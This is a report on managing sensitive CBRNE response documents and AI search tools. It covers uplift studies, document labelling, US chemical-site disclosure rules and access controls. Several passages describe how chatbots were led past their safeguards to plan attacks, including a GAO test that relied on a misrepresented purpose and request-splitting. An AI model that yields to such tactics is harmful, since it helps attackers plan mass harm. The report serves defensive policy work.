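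GAO was concerned that the chatbots had assembled the information in hours "rather than weeks or months", though it stressed that the information was not new. An official applying RAND's uniqueness test to each fact would have had little reason to restrict any of them.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators assigned each chatbot at random to one of the two scenarios and tested it once. They checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews, including one with the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one of the plans had roads in the wrong place.

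With a single run each, the test shows that such plans are possible, but not how often an ordinary user would succeed. GAO describes no comparison group that planned without AI, so "weeks or months" seems to be an estimate. Nobody tried to carry out the plans. None of the scenarios involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, and the chatbots were general-purpose, with no collection of response documents to draw on. A tool that only lists documents cannot write a plan, so the finding is most relevant to response tools that write answers, though applying it even to those is an extrapolation.

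The companies did not dispute the general point. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google said the tests used earlier models. All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the investigation, takes over as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027. She has announced that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety, and said that the threat is "no longer theoretical". The hearing could lead to rules for chatbots, but it is unclear whether they would also cover a fire service's search tool.

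### Controlled studies of uplift

Researchers use the term uplift for how much more capable of causing harm a person is with a tool than without it. Someone who gets a harmful plan from a chatbot might have written one nearly as good with a search engine, so measuring uplift requires a comparison group. What that group may use (the baseline) largely determines what the result means.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for all four CBRN domains. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, first defined who counts as a non-expert. In the chemical domain, for example, a non-expert was someone who had passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a degree in it. The team then gave 527 participants a fictional attacker and scenario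 and asked them to write a plan. One group used an ordinary search engine on the first day and revised their plans with a language model on the second. Another had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which participants had used the model.

The team calls uplift "material" only if it meets several conditions. Plans made with the model must score higher on average than plans made with a search engine by at least a tenth of the scale, and the difference must be statistically significant. For example, if the experts give the search-engine plans an average 20% chance of succeeding at a certain stage, they must give the plans made with the model at least 30%. The same measure must also improve by at least a tenth of the scale when people use the model to revise an existing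 plan.

| Domain | Model-assisted plans in which experts rated the instruction as expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

Expert-level instruction was about equally common in the chemical and radiological domains, but only the radiological plans improved meaningfully. A test that only looked for expert-sounding answers would have missed this difference. In at least one domain, the model also had opposite effects on writing a plan and revising one.

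The study tested a pre-release version of the model. Afterward, the developers trained it further on the problem areas and updated its content moderation system, and a repeat of the test no longer showed material uplift. The scores are expert opinions about written plans, as they have to be in this field.

The two other large controlled studies, both on biology, seem at first to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not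 getting all the help they could have had.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of whether language models help novices with biology work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little experience attempted tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All had the internet, and half also had leading language models with their safety filters switched off. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

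So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval meant that the models might have cut the completion rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Weaker evidence suggested some benefit. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked and succeeded at one task about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

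The simplest explanation for the two results is that models help much more with computer work than with laboratory work, which depends on manual skill and repeated practice. Planning is mostly computer work. The models in the laboratory trial are also more than a year old and considerably less capable than their successors, so the 5.2% should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

All three studies compared a language model with ordinary internet access. This baseline matters for response tools because a tool that ranks and lists documents is more like the control group's search engine than like the model. Nobody appears to have measured how much a better search engine for a specialist collection would help someone plan an attack.

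### Whether open guidance adds anything

The case for leaving open guidance in a response tool begins with RAND's findings. An attacker who lacks a particular fact can look for it elsewhere, go and see for themselves, or change the target, so a defender would have to close every source to make a difference. Response documents are also mainly about containing a hazard, not creating one, and the laboratory trial suggests that people with plenty of instructions still mostly fail at the practical work. Removing the guidance would therefore hinder an attacker only slightly, but it would certainly hurt responders, who use the same pages routinely.

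Information that is already available can still be hard to use. Zhang's control group had the whole internet and up to 13 hours, and did far worse than people who also had a model. GAO's chatbots also used old information. Software that shortens months of planning to an afternoon leaves the planner less time to lose interest, make a mistake or come to the attention of the police. Checking whether each fact is available elsewhere misses this help, which comes from selecting and arranging the facts.

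The reply is convincing about software that writes plans. It is much weaker for a tool that only lists open documents, because the attacker saves some searching but still has to read, select and arrange the material. Even a tool that writes answers should now be compared with public chatbots, which attackers can already use. If it draws only on open documents, it may add little to what a chatbot offers. Restricted documents could add more, because public chatbots do not have them. A service should also be wary of weak safeguards in its own tool. If the large companies keep tightening their safeguards, a fire service's assistant with none could become easier to misuse than their chatbots.

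### A break-even rule

Most of this disagreement is about quantities, so a service can write it as a rule. It should restrict a document when

A × U × H > R × D

Here A is the chance that someone tries to use the document for harm in a given year. U is the share of the document's help that they could not get elsewhere, from 0 to 1, and H is the harm that its full help would add. R is the number of legitimate uses per year, and D is the average loss per use from the delay that a restriction causes. The left side is the harm per year that the restriction should prevent, and the right side is the harm per year that it causes. H and D have to be in the same unit, which could be pounds, though a service might prefer to count injuries.

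The example service might try the rule on the two types of document above, with invented numbers:

| | Open guide to a toxic gas | Plan for a chemical works |
|---|---|---|
| A, chance of misuse per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| U, share not available elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| H, added harm | £10 million | £10 million |
| **A × U × H** | **£10** | **£800** |
| R, legitimate uses per year | 2,000 | 20 |
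| D, average loss from delay | £5 | £5 |
| **R × D** | **£10,000** | **£100** |
| Result | Leave open | Restrict |

The result for the gas guide holds even if the added harm is £1 billion. The left side would then be £1,000, only a tenth of the right side. For the two sides to balance, U would also have to be ten times higher, at 0.1. Someone who took the argument from speed seriously might claim a value of about that size.

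The result for the site plan is fragile because D is an average, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that once in ten years the restriction delays a crew during a real leak, at a cost of £8,000. That adds £800 a year to the right side, bringing it to £900, and the service should now leave the plan open. Alternatively, it could keep the restriction and lower D by giving crews a faster way through it.

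A service can count R from its search logs, but nobody appears to have measured A, H or D for any response tool. News reports show that A is above zero for AI in general. ABC News mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan shootings. Such cases can't be used to estimate a rate or to assess any single document. The uplift studies come closest to measuring U, but they measured what a language model adds to web search, not what a response document adds. Data on benefits is also scarce. RAND looked for figures on what the public gains from open data and found very little research.

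The rule is still useful when A is unknown, because a service can calculate how large A must be to break even. For the gas guide, the break-even value is £10,000 ÷ (0.01 × £10 million), or 1 in 10 per year. For the site plan, it is £100 ÷ (0.8 × £10 million), or 1 in 80,000. Few people would expect an attempt to misuse one particular open guide every decade, but a 1 in 80,000 chance is hard to dismiss for a plan of a dangerous site. RAND warned that interested parties may exaggerate the security benefits or the costs of a restriction, so whoever settles the numbers should have no stake in the result.

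Applying the rule to each document separately misses the danger of combining them, but a service can also apply it to a function of the tool. Suppose the example service is deciding whether to restrict the tool to listing site documents instead of writing answers that draw on several of them. With A and H as before and a U of 0.2, the left side is £200. If the list costs 50 legitimate users a year £2 each in extra reading time, the right side is £100, and the tool should show the list. If the average loss exceeds £4, as it easily could if some of those users are standing next to a leak, the service should keep the written answers.

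## Sorting the documents by sensitivity

The break-even rule applies to one document at a time, and the example service has 1,000 documents. The service therefore needs a procedure for deciding which documents to index and how to label them, clear enough that two staff members would usually make the same decision.

### Labelling a document step by step

Sorting starts with a list of every file that might enter the index, including attachments and old copies in shared folders. Each entry has a version and a date. A file without a sensitivity label stays out of the index, because the tool would otherwise return it to anyone. Crews cannot use the tool to find urgent new guidance until somebody labels it, so the service should set a deadline for labelling, such as 24 hours.

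Staff then find each document's owner and any marking it already has. A fire service holds files from chemical companies, police forces, ministries and research projects. The service can tighten a marking without asking the owner, but should ask before loosening one. If the owner no longer exists, the service decides for itself and writes down why.

Someone who knows the hazard and someone who uses such documents at incidents read the document passage by passage, because a first-aid procedure may include an appendix that lists a site's weak points. They can apply RAND's tests of usefulness, uniqueness and the balance of gain and loss to each passage.

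Reviewers give each document the tier of its most sensitive passage, unless they divide the document. At the example service, anyone may read open documents. Responder documents are for staff who deal with incidents, and specialist documents are for hazmat teams and the planners who work with them. How the service checks that a user belongs to one of these groups is a separate decision. The reviewers record the reason for each tier in a sentence, so that their successors can check whether it still holds.

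Finally, they set a review date. If the service reviews open documents every three years, responder documents every two and specialist documents every year, it will do 700 ÷ 3 + 250 ÷ 2 + 50 = 408 reviews a year, or about eight a week. It should review a document sooner if a new edition comes out, a site closes or the same facts are published elsewhere.

### Exclude, restrict, redact or split

Leaving a document out of the index is the surest protection, since a tool cannot reveal text it does not hold. This suits material that nobody needs during an incident, such as an audit of a factory's fences and cameras. However, a crew then gets no sign that the document exists. An entry with only a title and the owner's telephone number partly solves this, provided the title reveals nothing sensitive.

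Restricting a document to a tier keeps the full text together, with its warnings in place. However, legitimate users outside the tier, such as a crew from a neighbouring service, cannot open it. The protection also depends entirely on the login, so anyone with a stolen specialist password can open every specialist document.

Redaction, which removes only the sensitive words, works well when responders can act without them, as with a supplier's name. Redacting a procedure can be dangerous because a crew may not notice that a step or limit is missing. The redacted copy should mark each gap and list who holds the full version. Staff also have to delete the text itself, because a black box drawn over a line in a PDF can leave the words underneath, where a search tool will index them.

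Splitting a document into parts, each with its own tier, allows the protective part to stay open. It takes more expert time than the other choices, and the parts can become inconsistent when somebody revises only one.

The chemical works plan from the break-even example, with the rare delay at a leak included, shows what splitting can gain. Suppose the analysis of weak points accounts for 0.7 of the plan's U of 0.8, and 18 of the plan's 20 yearly uses, including any at a leak, need only the other pages. Suppose also that the expert's time for splitting costs £100 a year.

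| Per year | Restrict the whole plan | Split it and restrict only the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | £800 | £700 |
| Cost of routine delays | £100 | £10 |
| Cost of a rare delay at a leak | £800 | £0 |
| Expert time | £0 | £100 |
| Net benefit | −£100 | £590 |

The figures are invented, and the result depends on crews and attackers wanting different pages. Where they want the same page, splitting achieves nothing.

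### The US rules on worst-case chemical accidents

The United States has been making these choices for one collection of documents since the late 1990s. Sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances must file a risk management plan with the EPA. Part of the plan, the off-site consequence analysis, estimates how far a worst-case release would travel before it stopped being dangerous. The EPA intended to put these analyses on the internet. It decided against this in November 1998, according to a conference outline for company lawyers from the American Corporate Counsel Association (1999). The outline also includes the question of what would happen if people requested the data under freedom of information law.

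Congress responded with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which blocked freedom of information requests for the analyses for a year. During that year, the public could see only versions without the sites' names or locations. The government had to use the year to assess how much posting the analyses online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how much disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. It then had to write rules that minimized both the risk of crime and the risk of accidents. Most sites also had to hold a public meeting about their plans within 180 days, although small businesses could post a summary instead.

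The Act binds officials and approved researchers, who face fines of up to $1 million a year for wilful disclosure but no prison sentence. A company may still publish its own analysis. The executive summary of each plan is also unrestricted, so Congress in effect divided each plan into restricted and unrestricted parts.

The detailed rules followed in August 2000. eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), the government's online text of the regulation, showed them still in force in August 2026, with no amendments noted. They give different groups different access:

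| Who | What they may see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, online | Ten kinds of technical detail, such as the assumed wind speed, and whether an address might be in a danger zone | None |
| Anyone, in a federal reading room | Paper copies for up to ten sites a month, anywhere in the country | Photo identification and a signature |
| People who live or work nearby, in a federal reading room | Paper copies for every site that could affect their area | Proof of address or workplace, and a signature |
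| Officials, including volunteer firefighters | Electronic copies for their own state, and for others on request | Official use only |
| Approved researchers | The analyses, with site names | No passing on |

The regulation requires at least 50 reading rooms. Visitors may read and take notes but not photocopy or remove anything. Staff keep the sign-in records for no more than three years. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, updated in November 2025, lists no room in 13 states, including Minnesota, Oregon and Virginia. Some rooms require an appointment several days ahead so that staff can have paper copies printed and delivered.

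Local emergency planning committees, which bring together officials and responders, may show people the plans for local sites without checking their identity or keeping records. This only works where there is a committee to ask. A 2023 survey that the EPA cites found 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status.

Two features of these rules would suit a response tool. First, officials may pass an analysis to officials in their own state or an adjoining one, for official use, without going back to the EPA, which covers the case of a neighbouring crew that needs a site plan. Second, the address checker provides a fifth option, besides the four above, because it answers the question a resident is most likely to have without showing the document.

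### Twenty-six years of changes

Since 2000, the EPA has repeatedly changed its policy on the parts of the plan that the 1999 Act does not restrict. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the EPA's latest proposal, describes these changes. A 2017 rule required sites to give chemical hazard information within 45 days to anyone who asked for it. The EPA withdrew that requirement in 2019 on security grounds. In 2024 it restored a narrower version for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a site, a radius that covers 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic releases. EPA guidance gives sites three years from the rule's effective date to comply, so the duty does not apply until 2027.

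In 2024 the EPA also opened an online tool with most of the unrestricted data. In January 2025 industry groups asked the EPA to remove the tool, and it did so that April. The February 2026 proposal would bring the tool back and drop the duty on sites to answer requests. The restored tool would show each site's substances, safety data sheets, accident history, emergency arrangements and scheduled exercises. Users could search only by county or site name, and there would be no map. The EPA also asked for comments on keeping the tool offline permanently, while acknowledging that communities and emergency responders might then lack critical information.

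The case for restriction goes back to the Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000), one of the two studies that Congress had ordered. According to the EPA's summary, the report found that compiling data that is already public helps criminals identify targets. When the EPA withdrew the 2017 requirement, it added that people could read such a collection anonymously. The possible harm is large. In almost half of the worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals, more than 1,000 people lived within range, though a release would not injure all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* suggests that restriction might be the least costly way for the government to reduce the risk, but that it would leave the public less informed and site owners less accountable.

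Community groups reply that accidents are the danger people actually face. Chernila and Pacenza (2026) make this case in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, written for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of researchers and campaigners. They object that the EPA still relies on a security report more than 25 years old, even though it admits it knows of no new data linking publication to crime. The EPA's own study, the second that Congress ordered, concluded that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents significantly. Chernila and Pacenza calculate that the 2024 rule's information duties would cost $12.8 million a year, or $1,112 for each of the 11,510 registered sites. They argue that neighbours need to know about any potential release severe enough to attract terrorists.

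The evidence is thin on both the risk and the safety benefit of publication. A study of 84 deliberate incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries found no terrorist attack on such sites in North America after the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. Attacks are therefore rare, but this is weak evidence that publication is safe, because the EPA long restricted even the parts of the database that the law left open. The safety benefit is also uncertain, because reported accidents at registered sites fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the online tool existed. Still, accidents are a known harm that recurs every year, so any benefit from disclosure would recur as well.

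Most of this dispute is about public access to the data. Responders have a separate legal right to it, which weakens one of Chernila and Pacenza's examples. They write that the removal of the online tool left responders without essential information when a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, exploded in March 2026. Firefighters there were entitled to electronic copies as officials, but they may not have obtained any before the explosion. The example service should therefore load such documents in advance instead of relying on a right to request them.

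### Labels by audience and labels by harm

Documents from EU research projects often carry a dissemination level. *eNOTICE evaluation report on the CBRN TC quality label* (Di Giovanni and Xerri, 2023), written for a network of European CBRN training centres, lists four levels. PU means public. PP limits a document to participants in the funding programme, RE to a group that the project's partners choose, and CO to the partners themselves. The European Commission may read documents at every level.

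These levels specify who may read a document but not why. Partners might mark a report CO because it describes a gap in a detector's coverage, or because it contains an unfinished business plan, so the service cannot convert the level directly into a tier. PU shows that the owner has agreed to publication, and the service then only has to consider what the document adds to its collection. For the other three levels, it should ask the project's coordinator the reason for the restriction, preferably before the project ends and the partners disperse.

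In *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) Data Categorization Study*, Abdelhadi, Watson and colleagues (2024) classify data from CBRN detectors by how much harm a breach would cause. Their project, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the Department of Homeland Security, adopts a federal standard with three levels. A breach would have a limited adverse effect at the low level, a serious one at the moderate level, and a severe or catastrophic one at the high level. In the data that detectors send over a network, for example, they rate the time of a message low, its length moderate, and the addresses of the sending and receiving devices high.

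The standard separately rates the harm from disclosure of data, corruption of data and loss of access to it, then applies the highest rating to the whole system. This works for deciding how well to protect a computer, but would work badly for deciding who may read a response document. An ERG page would rate low for disclosure but high for corruption and loss of access, because a wrong distance or a missing page could get a crew hurt. Using the highest rating would therefore restrict access to a free book. A service using this method should set the tier from the disclosure rating alone, and use the other two ratings to decide how carefully to control editing and how many backups to keep.

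Abdelhadi and colleagues propose software that would learn to categorise the data and a dashboard to display the results, but they report no test of either. Detector data is also more uniform than response documents, so the three levels of harm would probably be easier to apply to those documents than the software would.

### Documents that are sensitive only together

Abdelhadi and colleagues also observe that data can become more sensitive when somebody connects it to other data. Security specialists call this aggregation, and the 1999 lawyers' outline already listed it as the "mosaic" problem. Suppose the example service has three open documents: a list of chemical sites, a table of average response times and a notice that a fire station will close for repairs. Each is harmless on its own, and the public has good reasons to want all of them, but together they could show where help would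 arrive late.

Reviewers who read one document at a time will miss this, and they cannot read every combination because the service's 700 open documents form 244,650 pairs and almost 57 million groups of three.

Reviewers can, however, record what kinds of fact each document contains. With six kinds (a site's name, its substances, its layout, its weaknesses, local staffing, and response times), there are only 15 pairs and 20 groups of three to judge. Once the reviewers have decided which combinations are too revealing, software can list every site for which the open documents together contain one of them. This method catches only the combinations that the reviewers thought of, and it cannot account for information an attacker gets from other sources.

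When a combination of documents is too revealing, the service can raise the tier of one document, ideally the one whose loss would matter least to responders and the public, or it can leave the labels alone and limit what the tool does with the documents. The American rules rely heavily on the second approach. Officials may tell the public the results for a particular site, but may not publish a state or national ranking of sites. The ten-site monthly limit makes it slow to build such a ranking by hand, and removing the map from the online tool would make it harder to compare sites. Chernila and Pacenza rightly consider losing the map and the search functions a loss to the public.

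Text that software writes from several documents, such as SafeMate's summaries, needs its own sensitivity label. A summary should start at the highest tier of any passage it draws on. The software should then check whether the combined details reveal something sensitive, which may happen even when every passage is open.

### Four documents from the example service

The reviewers at the example service have four documents on the table, all invented:

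| Document | Owner and marking | Decision | Tier | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing a contaminated casualty, 4 pages | The service, unmarked | Keep whole | Open | 3 years |
| Manual for a protective suit, 60 pages | Manufacturer, "customers only" | Restrict | Responder | 2 years |
| Plan for a chemical works, 40 pages | Site operator, "confidential" | Split into three | Open, responder and specialist | 1 year |
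| Report on a detector trial, 80 pages | EU project, CO | Exclude for now | None | 3 months |

The washing procedure takes a few minutes to review. It doesn't name a site, describe a weakness, or help anyone cause a release. The reviewers also check the last page, where an earlier author might have attached a list of equipment stores.

The most sensitive part of the suit manual is the table of substances that the suit does not keep out. Crews also need this part most, so redacting it would be the worst choice. The reviewers put the whole manual in the responder tier. This follows the manufacturer's marking and gives every firefighter the table. If the manufacturer prints the same table in a public brochure, there is no security reason to restrict the manual, and the reviewers should ask for permission to make it open.

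With the operator's agreement, the reviewers divide the plan for the chemical works into three parts. The open part is a one-page sheet that explains the alarm to neighbours and tells them to stay indoors. The crew's part, in the responder tier, covers entrances, water supplies, substances, distances and the layout. The analysis of which failures would do most damage goes into the specialist tier. It includes a warning that firefighters should keep away from a certain building during a fire. The reviewers copy this warning into the crew's part without the reasoning, because someone could die without the warning. All three parts share a version number, and nobody can publish a new edition of one without confirming that the others are still consistent with it.

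The detector report is harder to sort. Its CO marking limits it to the project's partners, and the service was not one of them. The reviewers keep it out of the index, ask the coordinator for permission and add an entry with the title and a contact. They would accept a version without the pages on what the detector missed. That version could go into the responder tier, and crews would still learn how long to wait for a reliable reading. The review date is short so that nobody forgets the request.

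For its totals, the service counts each part of a split document as a document.

### Signs of wrong labels

Over-marking, or giving a document too high a tier, leads to complaints. People repeatedly request access to the document, or crews keep opening it with the emergency override and reviewers later find that they were right to. If 19 of 20 overrides for one procedure were justified, its tier is almost certainly too high. Crews may also pass round printed copies, which defeats the restriction and leaves old versions in circulation.

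Some over-marking comes from rules that are too broad. The EPA restricted its whole database of risk management plans although the law covered only the worst-case analyses, and it now describes the reading rooms as an inefficient way to reach information that Congress chose not to restrict. Individual reviewers also have an incentive to mark documents too high, because people are more likely to blame them for a leak than for a delay. The service can check for over-marking by tracking the size of each tier. If the specialist tier grows from 50 documents to 150 without any new kind of material, the reviewers have probably become more cautious.

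Under-marking rarely produces complaints, since a person who finds something useful for an attack has no reason to report it, so the service has to look for under-marked documents itself. Software can compare passages across tiers, and where the same paragraph appears in an open document and a specialist one, at least one of the labels needs rechecking. A second pair of reviewers can also label a random sample without seeing the original tiers. If they reread 100 of the 700 open documents and find none under-marked, the whole tier could still contain up to about 19, at the 95% confidence level.

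When staff find a mislabelled document, they should remove it from the index before discussing the right label. Abdelhadi and colleagues describe a similar response to an imagined audit, in which staff isolate the mislabelled data, limit it to authorised people and then laboriously re-evaluate it. Staff can use the search logs to see who opened the document before it was removed. Devices that store documents for offline use will keep their copies until they reconnect, and the service cannot recall printed copies.

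## Deciding who may search which documents

Sensitivity tiers protect documents only if the service can tell who belongs in each tier. Stricter checks keep out more people who might cause harm, but also more responders, especially those outside the main service, such as volunteers, hospital staff and foreign teams.

### Six ways to grant access

| Method | Whom it stops | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
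|---|---|---|
| Open to all | Nobody | Nobody |
| Registration | People unwilling to create an account | Crews with no time to register during an incident |
| Proof of employment | Outsiders whom no employer will confirm | Volunteers, agency staff and retired advisers |
| Role-based rights | Colleagues whose job does not involve the documents | Hospital staff, and people covering for someone else |
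| Role plus incident and place | Authorised staff looking up sites unrelated to their work | Remote advisers, and crews preparing in advance |
| Individual vetting | People with a relevant record | Foreign teams, and recruits still waiting for a result |

Users who register supply their own details and can invent them, but registration still gives the service an account it can close and an address for warnings about a faulty document. CoE's *AI-Powered Knowledge Hub Search* describes this arrangement at a European centre for civilian crisis management, where many documents are public and registered users can also read members' material.

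The four stricter methods verify users by checking their identity or role against evidence from outside the conversation. Proof of employment usually means a work email address, a payroll record or a call to the employer. The firefighters at West, Texas, were volunteers, so a payroll check might have missed them.

Role-based rights give users access to the document tiers that go with their job. A nurse treating contaminated patients needs some documents from the responder tier but doesn't work for the fire service, so hospital staff need a role of their own. Roles also go out of date, since an officer who moves from the hazmat team to recruitment keeps the old access until somebody removes it.

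Access rights can also depend on the incident and its location. When the control room sends a crew to a leak at a chemical works, the tool opens that site's plan to them and closes it when the incident ends. A stolen password then exposes the plans of a few sites instead of all of them. But some people need a plan without being sent to the scene, including crews preparing for a possible incident, toxicologists advising by telephone and hospitals expecting casualties. The control room's records also become part of the security system, because a false emergency call could open a site's plan.

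Individual vetting means investigating each person, for example by checking criminal records or a terrorist watchlist. It works poorly for foreign teams, whose records are in another country, and it cannot identify a dangerous person who has no record.

### TRIPwire

TRIPwire is a free US government portal about improvised bombs. The *TRIPwire Brochure* (2025), from the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists the eligible users as bomb technicians, dog handlers, emergency services, military and government staff, intelligence analysts, and people who run or guard critical infrastructure. The list does not mention hospital staff, although some might qualify under another heading.

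Applicants for TRIPwire access spend about ten minutes on an online form, giving their citizenship status, job title, employer, work contact details and the name of someone who can confirm their employment. Support staff then check the email address and the reference, which takes about seven minutes according to CISA's *Technical Resource for Incident Prevention (TRIPwire) User Registration and Questionnaire* (2024). Once a year, the system emails the user and the reference to confirm that the details are correct and the user still needs access, but staff do not review this check.

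A reference suits volunteers better than a payroll check because a fire chief can vouch for them. Foreign teams have a harder time getting access. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2011) restricted access to US citizens unless a sponsor in the department waived the rule in writing. A waiver might suit an officer on a long exchange, but it would probably come too late for a foreign team flown in after an attack.

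CISA gathers many of the portal's documents, images and videos from public sources and adds expert analysis. Restricting access to the portal therefore protects the selection and analysis as well as any secret facts. A service might similarly restrict public documents that are sensitive only when combined.

### Authorised users and the need to know

The United States had a stricter system for Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI), its label for information about the weaknesses and security of high-risk chemical sites. CVI was part of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a regulatory programme that ran from 2007 until July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority expire.

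CISA's *Evaluating Need to Know for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* explains that a person could read CVI only if they were an authorised user, which involved training, and needed the particular information for their work. Whoever held the information judged that need case by case, typically for each document. DHS's *Sharing Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* told holders to ask for the person's authorised-user number, which they could confirm with a help desk. An impostor therefore needed a genuine number as well as a convincing reason for access, and authorised users could not browse everything.

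The need-to-know rules for local officials mainly covered people who carried out, supervised or advised on security work that CISA had approved or directed. A firefighter on the way to a burning plant might not have fitted that description, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) let DHS decide that someone outside the listed groups had a need to know in a particular circumstance. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, the limits on disclosure also had an exception for "exigent or emergency circumstances", and most of what first responders needed was not CVI.

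In *ChemLock and Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, Coyle proposes that ChemLock, the voluntary programme that CISA still runs for chemical sites, should presume that local first responders and police have a need to know. Crews would not have to argue for access, but a thief might be able to get in through any local officer's account.

CISA used both role and place to decide who could see what in its Gateway, an online map of infrastructure. According to CISA's description while CFATS was running, responders with basic access could see the names and locations of chemical sites in their own state, county and surrounding counties. A more restricted layer added details such as the risk tier the government had assigned each site. Including surrounding counties helps neighbouring crews, who often attend the same incidents. However, users had to complete several training courses before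 they could see any of this, so a crew that had not done the training beforehand would have had no access during an incident.

### The end of federal staff vetting

CFATS also required high-risk sites to have their staff and unescorted visitors to restricted areas vetted for links to terrorism. Companies cannot do this themselves because they have no access to the government's terrorist watchlist. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, describes the sites' four options. They could send names and dates of birth to CISA, use another DHS vetting programme, electronically verify a transport worker's credential, or inspect a badge from a federal programme that vets its holders. CISA considered the badge inspection weaker because a guard may not notice that a badge is forged, expired or revoked.

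When the programme ended in July 2023, it was continuously vetting about 500,000 people for about $500,000 a year. It had identified 13 people on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. At that rate, vetting the example service's 4,000 users would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding even one match. A match does not prove that someone is planning an attack, and vetting can miss an attacker who is not on the list. Vetting may also deter people from applying, an effect that the number of matches does not measure.

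The six companies and three trade associations that GAO interviewed called the loss of vetting their most significant challenge since CFATS ended. Such a small sample may not represent the whole industry, but CISA officials agreed that the gap posed significant risks. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary vetting. DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026, citing legal, privacy, compliance and resource concerns, and GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) summary page lists it as still open.

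A service that relies on someone else's vetting should decide in advance what it will do if the vetting stops. It might limit specialist access to people whose employment and role it can confirm itself.

### Wybitul's proposal for AI models

Safeguards on AI models mostly judge a request by its wording and the conversation around it. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that wording and conversation are not enough to judge many dual-use requests, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Users can easily lie about themselves. An attacker can also split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and get them answered one at a time. Wybitul proposes refusing dual-use requests by default and letting verified users unlock particular categories of knowledge.

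The provider first defines the content categories with help from experts, who divide a subject into small pieces of knowledge and judge how often each is used for harmless and harmful purposes. The provider then chooses how to verify users for each category. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, moderate-risk material requires an identity check, and high-risk material requires a biosafety certificate.

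The system next has to recognise when an answer falls into a restricted category. Wybitul considers three ways to do this:

- **Separate models:** The provider trains a different model for each level of access. An unverified user cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of models.
- **Expert modules:** One model keeps each restricted subject in its own component, and the system checks the user's rights whenever that component becomes active. Someone who prevented it from activating would also lose the knowledge in it. This design is entirely theoretical.
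- **External classifiers:** Separate software labels the model's output. Companies already use such classifiers for other safety purposes, but they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference.

Finally, the system's response depends on the risk and the certainty of the classification. If the system is confident that an answer is restricted, it refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock it. In a borderline case, it might write the answer but record the exchange in more detail and review the answer before showing it. Repeated violations could lead to tighter restrictions.

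Wybitul's strongest argument is that verification can reduce over-refusal. If a provider requires verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, no legitimate user is worse off, and some gain access. The argument is weaker when the provider restricts material that used to be open, because legitimate users then have to verify themselves to get the same answer.

To estimate that burden, Wybitul calculated that a badly calibrated system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. The figure comes from a million anonymised conversations with Anthropic's Claude, grouped by topic. Wybitul counted topics whose labels contained word fragments such as "virus", "immune" and "neuro". This probably included some biology unrelated to pathogens and missed relevant conversations with vaguer labels.

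The 0.85% figure does not apply to a response tool, because few people ask a general chatbot about pathogens, whereas people use a CBRNE tool specifically to look up hazardous substances. At the example service, 300 of the 1,000 documents are restricted to tiers above the open one. If users searched for all documents equally often, 30% of searches would be for a restricted document. The service would therefore need to verify most users before an incident, when a delay does little harm.

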